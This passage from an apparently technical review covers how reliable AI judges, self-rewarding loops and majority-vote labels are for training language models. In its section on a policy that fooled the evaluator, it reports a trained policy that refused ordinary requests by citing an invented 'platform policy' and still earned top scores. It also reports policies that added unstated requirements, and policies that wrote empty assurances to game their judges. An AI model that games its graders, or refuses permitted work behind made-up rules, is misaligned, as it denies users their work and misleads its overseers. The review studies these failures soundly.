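Agreement varies widely with the task. *HRLAIF* reports that basic AI labels match human preferences well on some categories of prompt but fall notably short on others. The table compares Lee and colleagues' best figures with those in Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026). Kohli tested nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on questions about short texts that 100 people had answered.

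| Task | Judge | Compared with | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better summary | PaLM 2 L | One annotator | 78.0% |
| More harmless reply | PaLM 2 L | One annotator | 72.1% |
| More helpful reply | PaLM 2 L | One annotator | 69.1% |
| Better explanation of events (AlphaNLI) | Best of nine | Majority of 100 people | 91.2% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (SNLI) | Best of nine | Majority of 100 people | 84.2% |
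| The same, with other texts (MNLI) | Best of nine | Majority of 100 people | 71.8% |

Lee and colleagues compare the 78.0% for summaries with the 73–77% at which human annotators agree with one another on this dataset. But they tested the judge only on pairs where the annotator had been confident, which are presumably easier. Kohli's questions are harder than average, because a third of them came from those on which people disagreed most. On RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with fixed correct labels, the best of the nine judges was right 95.5% of the time.

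Judges are less reliable when the answers are hard to check. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a judge with no reference answer caught 68% of the wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from strong ones. The judge also rejected 49.0% of the correct answers to the hardest quarter of the problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. Judges sometimes approve empty answers.

In another study they cite, training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made a policy worse than it was at the start, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. Such thresholds are only a rough guide.

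### Position, length and style

*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) models human labels as the true reward plus random noise, and AI labels as the true reward plus a fixed bias $\delta(x)$, such as a taste for long or confident answers. A policy can learn to exploit this bias. The model describes AI judges well, but human labels can be biased in the same way, as when labelers liked copied sentences and attorneys preferred longer documents.

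Lee and colleagues measured the effect of position by swapping the two answers and counting how often a judge chose the same position both times. PaLM 2 L did so for 18% of pairs, the smaller PaLM 2 S for 21% and the smallest model, PaLM 2 XS, for 56%. Random choices would give 50%, but chance can't explain the smallest model's result, because it chose the second answer in 99% of the pairs where it kept the same position. PaLM 2 L chose the first answer in 94% of such pairs. All nine of the newer models that Kohli tested as judges favoured the first answer on RewardBench, despite instructions to avoid this.

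Swapping the answers does not correct a preference for length. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested for this preference in reward models, which can pick up biases from their training labels. For school mathematics problems, the researchers paired a correct answer of about 170 words with a wrong one of similar length, then had a model lengthen the correct answer to nearly 480 words. An unbiased reward model should prefer the correct answer equally often in both versions. An older model preferred it much more often when it was long. Several newer models, whose developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, preferred it less often when it was long, because they penalised long answers even when these were right.

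Fein and colleagues also found a bias against expressions of doubt. When they put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of the correct answer, the five reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. All five also preferred a wrong answer without this phrase to the same wrong answer with it. A policy trained on such scores would learn to sound certain whether or not it was right. The researchers reduced the biases related to length, doubt and position by removing a single direction from the reward model's internal representation of the answer. This didn't work for the biases related to flattery of the user or the style of particular language models.

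A judge's preference for a certain style matters most when it compares its own writing, or that of a closely related model, with someone else's. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that judges scored their own summaries higher than other summaries that people considered equally good. The better a model was at recognising its own text, the stronger this preference was. Earlier work that Fein and colleagues cite found that reward models slightly preferred answers from models built on the same base.

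### Why more judges add little

If each judge has its own quirks, a vote among several should cancel them out. This works for independent errors. Suppose the error in one vote has variance $v$ and the errors of any two judges have correlation $\phi$. The average of $k$ votes then has variance $v\,(1+(k-1)\phi)/k$, whereas the average of $n$ independent votes has variance $v/n$. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent votes that the panel is worth:

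$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\phi}$$

Kohli marked each judge's answers right or wrong on 1,000 items per dataset and measured how strongly the judges' errors were correlated. On MNLI, the average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to $9/(1+8\times 0.391)$, or 2.18, independent votes. Five judges were equivalent to 1.96, and at this correlation adding more judges could not raise the equivalent above $1/0.391$, or about 2.6.

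The last column of the next table gives the simulated accuracy of a majority vote in which the judges keep their individual error rates at each difficulty level (easy, medium and hard) but make their mistakes independently.

| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel | Best single judge | Independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
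| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

A hypothetical example shows why the panel falls so far short. Suppose every judge gets the same 20% of items wrong, and each is right 85% of the time on the rest, independently of the others. One judge is then right 68% of the time, a majority of three 75% and a majority of nine just under 80%. Even a thousand judges would stay below 80%, because voting can't correct a mistake they all make.

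The judges also shared errors on MNLI. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When they all gave the same label, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. Unanimity is therefore much weaker evidence that a label is correct than it looks. Likewise, the three-model panel that Mahmoud and colleagues used to catch rubric judges' mistakes can't be used to find errors that its members share with the judge.

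Using models from different companies barely helped. The average correlation was about 0.44 between models from the same company and 0.39 between models from different companies. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Changing the prompt's wording made almost no difference. When the judges reasoned before they voted, the correlation rose to 0.456 and the panel's accuracy fell to 69.2%.

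More sophisticated ways of combining the votes didn't help the panel much either. Kohli gave more weight to the more accurate judges, and tried a standard method that estimates each judge's error rates from the votes alone. The best stable result closed 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. Gupta and Joshi mention a method that models the judges' shared errors and beats a majority vote on most benchmarks, but nobody has yet trained a policy with it.

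Some of the gap comes from Kohli's definition of a mistake. If 51 people choose one label and 49 choose another, nine judges that agree with the 49 are counted as sharing an error, though their answer is hardly worse. Ambiguity isn't the main cause, however, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on items where at least 80% of people agreed. Voting still helps a developer who doesn't know which judge is best. On MNLI, the nine judges averaged 67.5% individually, and a vote gains about 4.5 points over that average. This evidence all comes from tasks with two or three possible verdicts, and the correlation could be different for long answers.

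### A policy that fooled the evaluator

Errors that judges share are especially dangerous when one judge trains the policy and another checks the result. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether judges are more useful for training when they reason before scoring. They used the scores of one strong model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality. It scored about 164,000 answers to varied prompts on a scale from 0 to 9, and smaller Qwen3 models learned to predict those scores.

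Some of these judges learned to give a score without writing any reasoning. Others first learned to copy gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning and score, then trained with GRPO on a reward that fell with the square of their error. GRPO mostly taught them to finish their output in the right format. The two kinds of judge performed similarly on a fixed test. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with gpt-oss-120b and 0 is chance, a 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning scored 87.8 and an 8-billion-parameter judge with reasoning scored 89.3.

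The researchers then used the judges to train three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps, with eight answers per prompt. Gpt-oss-120b scored the policies on 1,000 new prompts but wasn't used directly to train them. With judges that didn't reason, most policies reached the top score of 9 from their own judge, while the scores from gpt-oss-120b fell sharply. Larger judges only delayed the fall, and a KL penalty didn't prevent it.

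When policies were trained with reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the scores that gpt-oss-120b gave them rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. These scores were the experiment's measure of success, but when Liu and colleagues read the answers of the policy based on Llama-3.1-8B, they found that it had stopped doing what users asked.

One prompt asked for at least 350 words on habits to change to become successful. The policy refused, claiming that "platform policy" forbade writing text. It then added a line announcing the end of the response, called its refusal correct, and made up a rule that banned exactly this request. The judge, gpt-oss-120b, treated the invented rule as real and gave the refusal a 9. The researchers inspected more than 100 answers, and the policy used the same strategy in all of them. The judge's instructions already warned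 against such manipulation, and gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect this trick after the researchers added warnings aimed at it.

The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge from outside the experiment. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from Gemini 2.0 Flash. The Llama policy scored 89.6% there, just above DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%) and below OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts. The other two policies did not do as well on this benchmark, so discovering the trick depended partly on the base model.

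A policy trained with a judge that compared answers in pairs learned an even more effective trick. It added requirements that the user had never stated and then met them, and GPT-4.1 tended to mark down the other answer for ignoring them. The policy scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, close to o3 on both. Training took about six times as long because the judge had to compare every answer in a group with every other.

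Liu and colleagues varied the judges to find out what made the difference:

| Judge | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | Gpt-oss-120b's scores for the trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low by the end |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from gpt-oss-120b | 89.7 | Low by the end |
| 8B, reasoning learned without copying | 86.0 | Low by the end |
| 8B, copied reasoning of about 43 tokens | 79.9 | Mostly low |
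| 8B, copied reasoning of about 200 tokens | 86.0 | In between |
| 8B, copied reasoning of about 980 tokens | 89.3 | High |

Agreement doesn't explain the pattern, since the judge with rubrics agreed with gpt-oss-120b slightly more than the best reasoning judge did. High scores required a judge that had copied long stretches of gpt-oss-120b's reasoning. Liu and colleagues conclude that supervision of the reasoning process is essential. A less favourable reading is that the small judge also copied gpt-oss-120b's weaknesses, so a policy that exploits this judge uses errors that gpt-oss-120b shares, rather than the errors peculiar to a non-reasoning judge, which gpt-oss-120b can detect.

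Copying can't be the full explanation, because GPT-4.1 had no part in the training and accepted the same kind of answer. This fits Kohli's finding that models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. Checking whether the judges stood by their verdicts would not have helped much either, since gpt-oss-120b gave a coherent justification for its score of 9, as people in Wu's experiment did for choices they had never made. Anyone who had asked for 350 words and received a refusal would have noticed the problem at once.

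## Models trained on their own judgements

In the last experiment, the judges stayed fixed while the policies learned to fool them. When a policy serves as its own judge, each round of training changes the judge too. The labels could then improve each round, or the model could become increasingly confident in its mistakes.

### A model that scores its own answers

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, trained Meta's Llama 2 70B on its own judgements. They first trained it to imitate 3,200 human-written answers and to judge answers using 1,630 scored examples. People had ranked the answers in these examples but hadn't explained their rankings, so a model wrote the explanations and scores, and the researchers kept the ones that agreed with the human order.

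After that, each round had five steps:

1. A separate, fixed model writes new prompts.
2. The current model writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model scores each answer from 0 to 5, adding points for qualities such as relevance and clarity. It does this three times, and the researchers average the scores.
4. The best and worst answers to each prompt form a preference pair, unless their scores are equal.
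5. DPO trains the model on these pairs, and the trained model starts the next round.

The first round used 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942. GPT-4 compared the models' answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo to produce the win rates below.

| Model | Win rate | Agreement with human rankings of pairs | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on human answers only | – | 65.1% | – |
| Trained on human answers and scored examples | 9.94% | 78.7% | 1,092 |
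| After one self-judged round | 15.38% | 80.4% | 1,552 |
| After two self-judged rounds | 20.44% | 81.7% | 2,552 |

The win rate doubled, but so did the length of the answers, and judges tend to favour long answers. The researchers also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written each one. They preferred the later models, but they could still see which answer was longer.

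Most of the improvement in judging came from the scored examples, which drew on people's judgements and raised agreement with human rankings by 13.6 points. The two self-judged rounds added only 3.0. Over those two rounds, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 60.3% to 57.7%. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the loop mainly helps a model make better use of the knowledge it already has, and they expect the gains to level off.

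### Training the judge as well

In that loop, the model got no further training in judging after the human examples. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) adds such training by having the model judge its own judgements. The starting model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, writes seven answers to each prompt and scores each one 11 times. The researchers take the answer whose scores vary most. The model compares two judgements of that answer, such as one that gives it 2 points and one that gives it 5, and decides which follows the scoring instructions better. The winning and losing judgements form a preference pair, and DPO trains the model on pairs of judgements and pairs of answers together.

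To stop answers from getting longer, the researchers picked the shortest of the high-scoring answers as the preferred one and the longest of the low-scoring answers as the rejected one. They used the same kind of length control in a comparison run without judge training. The table gives length-corrected win rates against GPT-4 Turbo. The model's win rate was 25.47% before the first round.

| Round | With judge training | Without judge training |
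|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.85% | 26.93% |
| 2 | 32.66% | 30.38% |
| 3 | 35.45% | 34.87% |
| 4 | 39.44% | 35.49% |

It isn't clear that better judging caused the final lead. The researchers trained the judge only in the first two rounds, and most of the gap appeared in the fourth. They also had each model pick the best and worst of seven answers written by the starting model. The judge-trained model agreed with GPT-4 more often in the first two rounds, but by the fourth the two models' agreement rates were nearly equal, at 64.5% and 64.4%. On Arena-Hard, the final scores were 29.1% and 27.3%, each with a margin of error of about two points.

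The researchers stopped training the judge because its biases were growing. When two judgements gave different scores, the model preferred the one with the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. Training on those preferences taught it to give high scores, and its average rose from 4.1 to over 4.7 out of 5. A judge that gives nearly every answer full marks can't rank them. A policy can exploit a fixed judge's bias without making it grow, but here the model's preference for high scores became part of its own training data.

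Later work moved away from general scores out of five. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) has the model judge its reasoning step by step, because the earlier loops did poorly in mathematics. Other researchers replaced written judgements with simpler signals, such as how often a model's answers agree. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and found that self-training works where answers can be checked, as in code and mathematics, and gets worse elsewhere. They also found that almost all new systems for self-critique rely on an outside signal, such as the result of running a program.

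### Why the loop can work at all

One reason is that judging can be easier than answering. In the Countdown puzzle, a player combines given numbers to reach a target. Finding a way to make 24 from 2, 4 and 8 takes searching, but anyone can quickly confirm that (8 − 2) × 4 works. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, had small Qwen3 models solve such puzzles and check their own solutions. The models improved much more than they did with a reward for confidence. Around step 200, the rewards became less accurate as the policy began to exploit its own checking, but then recovered. Without earlier instruction training, the smaller model improved with only one of the two checking prompts tried. Countdown is an especially favourable case, since a few lines of code could do the checking.

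The other reason is that training can sharpen what a model already tends to say. Suppose the policy earns 1 for its own most common answer to a problem and 0 for any other, and that answer currently has probability $p$. With the usual KL penalty, the best policy gives it with probability

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + (1-p)}$$

With $\beta = 1$ and $p = 0.4$, repeated updates raise the probability to 0.64, 0.83 and 0.93. A real training step makes only part of the change in each update. He and colleagues prove that the policy ends up always giving the answer that was most common at the start, whether right or wrong, provided that this answer stays the most common and each update makes it more likely.

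Training a model to give its own most common answer, known as sharpening, can raise its accuracy. Suppose a model's samples are correct 50% of the time, but its most common answer is correct on 70% of problems. If training on one problem doesn't affect the others, sharpening raises accuracy to 70% and no further. A user could get the same 70% without training by sampling many answers to each problem and taking the most common one, but after training a single sample is enough.

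### What the guarantees cover

In *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the first theoretical guarantees for repeated rounds. Their reward is the log-probability that the model assigns to its own answer, rather than a score from a judge that reads the answer. With $\beta = 1$, an exact update squares the probability of every answer and rescales the results to add up to one. Probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 after one update, and the first reaches 0.94 after two.

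The analysis depends on how confident the model is at the start. Fu and colleagues measure this with

$$\kappa = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\pi(y^*(x) \mid x)}\right]$$

where $y^*(x)$ is the model's most likely response to prompt $x$. If that response always has a probability of 0.5, $\kappa$ is 2. For long responses, $\kappa$ can be enormous. A response of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability of about 0.00003 as a whole, so $\kappa$ is over 37,000.

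A single round of training can fail when $\kappa$ is large. Fu and colleagues count a prompt as a failure if the model still gives its favourite response a probability of at most one half. In the worst case, the share of failed prompts is at least about $\sqrt{\kappa_0 \log|\Pi| / n}$, where $\kappa_0$ is the starting value of $\kappa$, $n$ is the number of training examples and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that training could choose from. Over several rounds, the effect of a weak starting model shrinks exponentially, and the remaining error falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

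These results assume that training can reach the ideal policy for each round. They also assume that, for every prompt and in every round, the favourite response has at least some minimum probability and leads the runner-up by a fixed margin. This is a strong assumption for the later rounds, when the loop might go wrong. The results also define failure as low confidence, so a model that becomes certain of a wrong answer counts as a success. The theory helps explain why a loop settles, but whether it settles on correct answers depends on what the model favoured at the start.

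### Majority votes as labels

*TTRL* (2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, samples 64 answers to each problem from the policy and uses the most common one as the reference answer. Ordinary answer matching then rewards the samples that agree with it, and the policy trains on 32 of the 64. The method doesn't need the problems' solutions, so the model can train on the same problems it will be tested on, which is why it is called "test-time".

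The majority answer can be wrong while most of the rewards are right. Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 12, and the policy writes 16 answers:

| Answer | Times given | Reward from the vote | Reward it should get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 12 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Twelve other numbers | 1 each | 0 | 0 |

The vote picks 7, which is wrong, but 12 of the 16 rewards (75%) are what a correct checker would have given. Most of the wrong answers aren't 7, so they still get zero.

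Gupta and Joshi report that, at the start of one run in *TTRL*, only 37% of the majority labels were correct but 92% of the rewards were. A correct label makes every reward correct, so about 87% of the rewards on the other 63% of problems must have been correct too. On those problems, the wrong majority answer and the correct answer together therefore made up only about 13% of the samples. The rewards were accurate because the model's answers were scattered and mostly wrong.

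A high share of correct rewards doesn't mean training goes in the right direction. In the example, GRPO gives each 7 an advantage of +2.08, while the only correct answer gets −0.48, the same as every other answer that isn't 7. The vote accepts 3 of the 15 bad answers and rejects the only good one, so $a = 0.2$, $b = 1$ and $J = -0.2$. As training makes 7 more common, the rewards become less accurate. Once 7 makes up 12 of the 16 samples, at most four rewards can be right, although the label hasn't changed.

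*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two reasons for a wrong label. The model's most likely answer may be wrong, or another answer may happen to appear more often in the sample. Drawing more samples helps only in the second case. The majority answer can be wrong very often on hard problems. Gupta and Joshi cite error rates of 26% for MATH-500 and 73% for AIME 2024 from *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

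Training on majority votes has produced large gains. According to Gupta and Joshi, it raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024 from 12.9 to 40.2, though the model may have seen the test problems in pretraining.

### Rising rewards and falling accuracy

He and colleagues tested what happens when such training runs longer. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, once with majority votes and once with true answers. At first, majority votes worked at least as well as true answers on three competition benchmarks. Later, accuracy fell while the training reward kept rising. Gupta and Joshi report that the share of correct rewards in one such run fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps.

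Sharpening alone could explain this drop in the share of correct rewards. As the samples for each problem converge on the majority answer, this share approaches the share of problems whose majority answer is correct. But sharpening doesn't explain why accuracy on the benchmarks fell, since by the argument above it should have levelled off. The proof assumes that the most common answer to each problem never changes. This assumption probably fails when a model trains on thousands of problems, because learning to answer one problem affects its answers to others. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) attributes the collapse to this coupling between tasks. In the extreme case, a policy that answered every problem with the same number would always agree with itself and earn the full reward.

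He and colleagues tried five rewards based on a model's own outputs, tuning the settings for each separately. Nearly every setting eventually led to worse performance, and even the most stable one collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. One reward multiplied the probabilities of all the tokens, so the policy learned to write very short answers. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token answer has a joint probability of 0.35 and a 50-token answer 0.005. Rewards that averaged the model's certainty over all tokens led to longer answers, because the policy could raise the average by repeating predictable text. Majority voting was among the slowest rewards to fail.

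Small datasets seem safer. Training stayed stable for 600 steps on 32 or 128 problems but collapsed on 512 or more. He and colleagues think the model learns its own answers to a few problems without changing much otherwise. The policy trained on 32 problems moved less than half as far from the original model as the one trained on 512.

Accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 improved even when nearly all of the 32 majority answers were wrong. He and colleagues conclude that sharpening on one problem can help on another. They also trained the model on six problems that it mostly got wrong, one at a time, and it learned to solve two others. However, the model had already learned to solve those two when it trained on them alone, so they were unusually likely to improve. Like the gains that other Qwen models made with random rewards, gains after training on wrong answers are weak evidence of the labels'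 quality.

Some models train for much longer than others before collapsing. When trained on majority votes, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40, while a Qwen model that had first learned to imitate a stronger reasoning model remained stable. In a comparison of seven models, those that collapsed later also gained more from training with true answers. He et al. therefore propose using the time to collapse to test whether a model is worth training, since measuring it takes little compute. They say the test needs no true answers, but they define collapse as the point where fewer than 1% of the rewards are correct, which can't be measured without true answers.

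### Asking the model whether it is right

Majority voting needs short answers that a program can compare. Rentschler and Roberts (2026) tried a more general reward in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*. After Qwen3-4B-Base answered a GSM8K problem, they asked the same model "Is the answer correct?" and used the log-probability of "Yes" as the reward. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did when the reward was based on the true answers. Part of this gain may come from the model learning to put its answer where the scoring program looks for it.

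With further training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The policy had started to write empty assurances, for instance that "the only logical conclusion" was that its answer was correct. At least early in training, using a frozen copy of the model as the judge worked about as well as using one that changed along with the policy, so updating the judge doesn't seem to have mattered much. Averaging the verdicts of four different models made the reward smoother but didn't prevent the collapse. The policy found phrases that got favourable verdicts from most of them, as one would expect if the judges share many of their errors.

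Showing the judge the true answer on 10% of the prompts kept training stable, and 1% was nearly as good. The logarithm in the reward may explain why so few prompts were enough. Suppose that when the judge doesn't have the true answer, an empty assurance raises the probability of "Yes" from 0.90 to 0.99, which adds about 0.1 to the reward. If the judge does have the true answer, and the probability of "Yes" for a wrong answer drops from 0.99 to 0.00001, the reward falls by 11.5. Even if this happens on only one prompt in a hundred, the loss is slightly larger than the total gain from the assurance on the other 99.

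### Problems lost behind a steady average

A model's average accuracy can hide the harm that sharpening does. Suppose that, out of 100 problems, a model solves 40 of them 60% of the time, another 20 of them 20% of the time, and the rest never, for an average accuracy of 28%. If the correct answer is the model's most common answer only for the first 40, sharpening raises accuracy on those to 100% and lowers it on the next 20 to zero. The average rises to 40%, but the model can no longer solve 20 problems that it used to solve occasionally.

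Gupta and Joshi cite results pooled over three models, which lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and newly learned only 0.7%, while average accuracy stayed flat or rose. The figures come from *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which proposes monitoring each problem during training. Two of its measures are the share of samples that match the majority answer and how often the majority answer has recently changed. Developers can calculate both without knowing the solution, but can't tell from either whether a stable majority is right.

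### Repeated training that changes little

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) seem to contradict these results in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (an operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect). They gave models a trait, such as superstitious optimism or a cynical view of human nature, and then repeatedly trained new models on text from their predecessors. The trait usually stayed the same or faded. It grew clearly stronger in only 12 of 270 trials with free-form documents. Growth was also sensitive to small changes. In one set-up with chat answers, a trait grew with 24 initial examples but faded with 26.

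Roe and colleagues, however, trained each new model to imitate all the sampled text, without selecting the better samples. Imitating an unselected sample of a model's own answers doesn't change the model on average, because each answer already appears as often as the model tends to write it. In self-rewarding loops, by contrast, a score or a vote makes some answers count for more. Roe and colleagues also started each round from the original model, so changes to the model itself couldn't build up.

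They also tested DPO. The preferred answer in each pair came from the latest model and the rejected one from the original model, and no judge read either.

| What the next round learns from | Where the next round starts | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| All of the previous model's text | Original model | Trait stays the same or fades |
| Latest model's answers preferred to the original's | Latest model | Trait grows |
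| Latest model's answers preferred to the original's | Original model | Trait mostly stops growing |
| Answers with the model's own highest scores preferred | Latest model | Higher win rates and longer answers over two rounds |
| Samples that match the model's own majority | Latest model | Accuracy rises, then falls on large datasets |

The loops that changed the model most combined a preference for certain answers with continued training of the same model. Roe and colleagues suggest limiting continued training as a defence. Starting again from the original model might also slow the collapse of self-rewarding loops, but they didn't test this. Their experiments measured personality traits, not whether answers were correct.

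### What a little outside checking does

Methods that stabilise training without outside information can delay a collapse, but according to Gupta and Joshi they can't correct a majority that is consistently wrong. Even a few outside checks can do more. In one study that they cite, the policy samples several answers to each problem, and a system tries to prove only the majority answer in Lean. For one of three models, training with these checks gave an average of 35.40 over nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 for training with true answers. The other two models came similarly close. The outside check doesn't have to be perfect, since about 15% of the answers accepted by this proof system, which is the one from the section on checkers, were wrong.

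In another study in the same review, researchers obtained correct labels for 20% of the problems. This prevented a collapse when they chose the problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random. A correct label only helps if the majority answer is wrong. If 250 of 1,000 majority answers are wrong, 200 labels assigned at random correct about 50 of them and leave 200 wrong. Using all 200 labels on wrong answers would leave only 50. Real selection can't be that accurate, because nobody knows in advance which majority answers are wrong. A split vote is a useful sign that the majority may be wrong, but it doesn't reveal mistakes that the model makes consistently.

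True answers on 1% of prompts were enough for Rentschler and Roberts, while labels for a random 20% of the problems failed here. The likely reason is that their policy had learned phrases that worked on almost any problem, so checks on a few problems discouraged those phrases everywhere. A wrong majority answer is specific to its problem, so a label for one problem does little to correct another.

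An inaccurate outside check can also help if it only adjusts the vote. Gupta and Joshi report that when a verifier ran code to check answers, only 25% to 39% of the answers it accepted were correct. Giving accepted answers more weight in the vote still beat plain majority voting for all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, but discarding rejected answers made results worse. If only 10% of the answers to a hard problem are correct, an answer with a 30% chance of being correct should get more weight.

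Labels from an outside source can be worse than a model's own. When *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* replaced the model's scores with those of Starling-RM-34B, a much larger reward model, the length-corrected win rate after one round was 24.6% instead of 27.9%, perhaps because Starling favours long answers. Compilers and proof checkers are more trustworthy, according to He and colleagues, because they stay equally reliable as the policy improves. Their rules stay the same, but the answers they have to check change, and the rule-based checkers that Huang and colleagues tested rejected more of the correct answers from stronger models than from weaker ones.

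## Comparing the sources on the same tasks and combining them

Most of the error rates so far come from different tasks, so a developer can't use them to choose a source for a given prompt. Comparing sources requires having them label the same answers and knowing which labels are right. Few studies have several sources label the same answers, and in most of those, one of the sources also provided the labels treated as correct.

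### One set of pairs, four ways of labelling

The most useful comparison comes from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which describes a dataset built at Skywork AI for training reward models. Annotators labelled part of the dataset under a strict protocol. They could use search engines and language models, and they had to look up facts and have a model run any code, but they made the final decisions themselves. The researchers treated these labels as "gold", then labelled the same pairs again in four ways and counted how often the new labels matched.

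| Source of the new labels | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without model tools | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with retrieved examples | 93% | 84% |

The model's prompt includes up to eight retrieved examples, which are similar pairs with gold labels. People beat the models by 6 points on objective pairs and by 13 on subjective ones, where the answer could be controversial.

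The gold labels, though, were made by people with help from models. If a model was right about a pair and the annotators were wrong, the comparison counts the model as wrong. People without tools lose points wherever the tools had changed an annotator's mind. The retrieved examples also show the model how these annotators decide. The 93% therefore measures how well a model reproduces the gold labels, and the share of correct labels could be higher or lower. The paper doesn't state how many pairs the test included, or how much human work went into each label in the last two rows.

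Suppose, though, that the gold labels are right and the other sources' mistakes are random. The formula for flipped pairs then implies that, on subjective pairs, human labels push the policy towards the better answer at 52% of full strength and model labels at 26%. About five model labels would carry as much information as one human label. Five model labels cost a few cents, so random errors alone would be a poor reason to pay people. The better reason is that models repeat one another's mistakes, as Kohli's nine judges did.

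Liu and colleagues also measured what the labels did to a reward model's average benchmark score. Adding pairs that models alone had filtered raised it by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. In another test, the same annotators worked in three ways on three comparable sets of pairs:

| What the annotators had | Gain in average score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and the two answers | 0.4 |
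| Also model-written notes on the task and on what a good answer needs | 1.1 |
| Also search engines and language models | 3.2 |

The gain of 0.4 points could be due to chance, because reward models trained on the three sets before this test had differed by up to 0.6 points. Most of the benefit of human labels came from people who could look things up.

The better labels also led to better policies. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 33.2 on four benchmarks after imitation training. Reinforcement learning raised this to 34.4 with the better of two older Skywork reward models and to 40.9 with the new 8-billion-parameter reward model. Language models grade most of these benchmarks, so part of the gain could come from a style that those models score highly.

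### The same training on different labels

Another experiment in *Skywork-Reward-V2* comes closer to comparing programs, people and models. The researchers trained a separate reward model on each of nearly 40 public preference datasets, always in the same way. Four of them show how much the source matters:

| Source of the labels | Users' preferences | Correct answers | Content over style | Average of seven benchmarks |
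|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes by chatbot users (Arena, 100,000 votes) | 69.4 | 60.3 | 58.4 | 61.7 |
| Hired annotators (HelpSteer3) | 65.5 | 59.6 | 70.4 | 68.2 |
| GPT-4 (UltraFeedback) | 64.4 | 61.8 | 71.8 | 68.8 |
| Tests run on code (AceCodePair) | 56.6 | 59.7 | 72.5 | 65.0 |

The model trained on users' votes was the best at predicting users' votes, as expected, because the benchmark in the first column comes from the same website. It was the worst on RM-Bench, in the third column, which pairs a correct answer with a slightly wrong one and varies the style of both. The model trained on test results was the best on RM-Bench and the worst at predicting votes. RM-Bench includes code, which gives that model an advantage, and the datasets differ in their prompts, answers and size as well as their labels. Still, a developer who picks a label source by its average score could easily miss that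 it does poorly on the task the product needs.

Liu and colleagues found a similar split when they had all their labelling language models vote as a panel and compared it with their best reward model, which was trained on human-guided labels. The panel scored higher on two benchmarks of correctness (89.6 against 87.2, and 87.8 against 83.4), but the reward model was better at predicting users' preferences (79.8 against 75.7).

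### Sending each pair to a person or a model

If people are better at labelling some pairs and models are nearly as good at others, using one source for everything seems wasteful. But mixing the two without a plan doesn't achieve much. Lee and colleagues trained on human and AI labels together and saw no improvement over human labels alone, though they thought other set-ups might do better.

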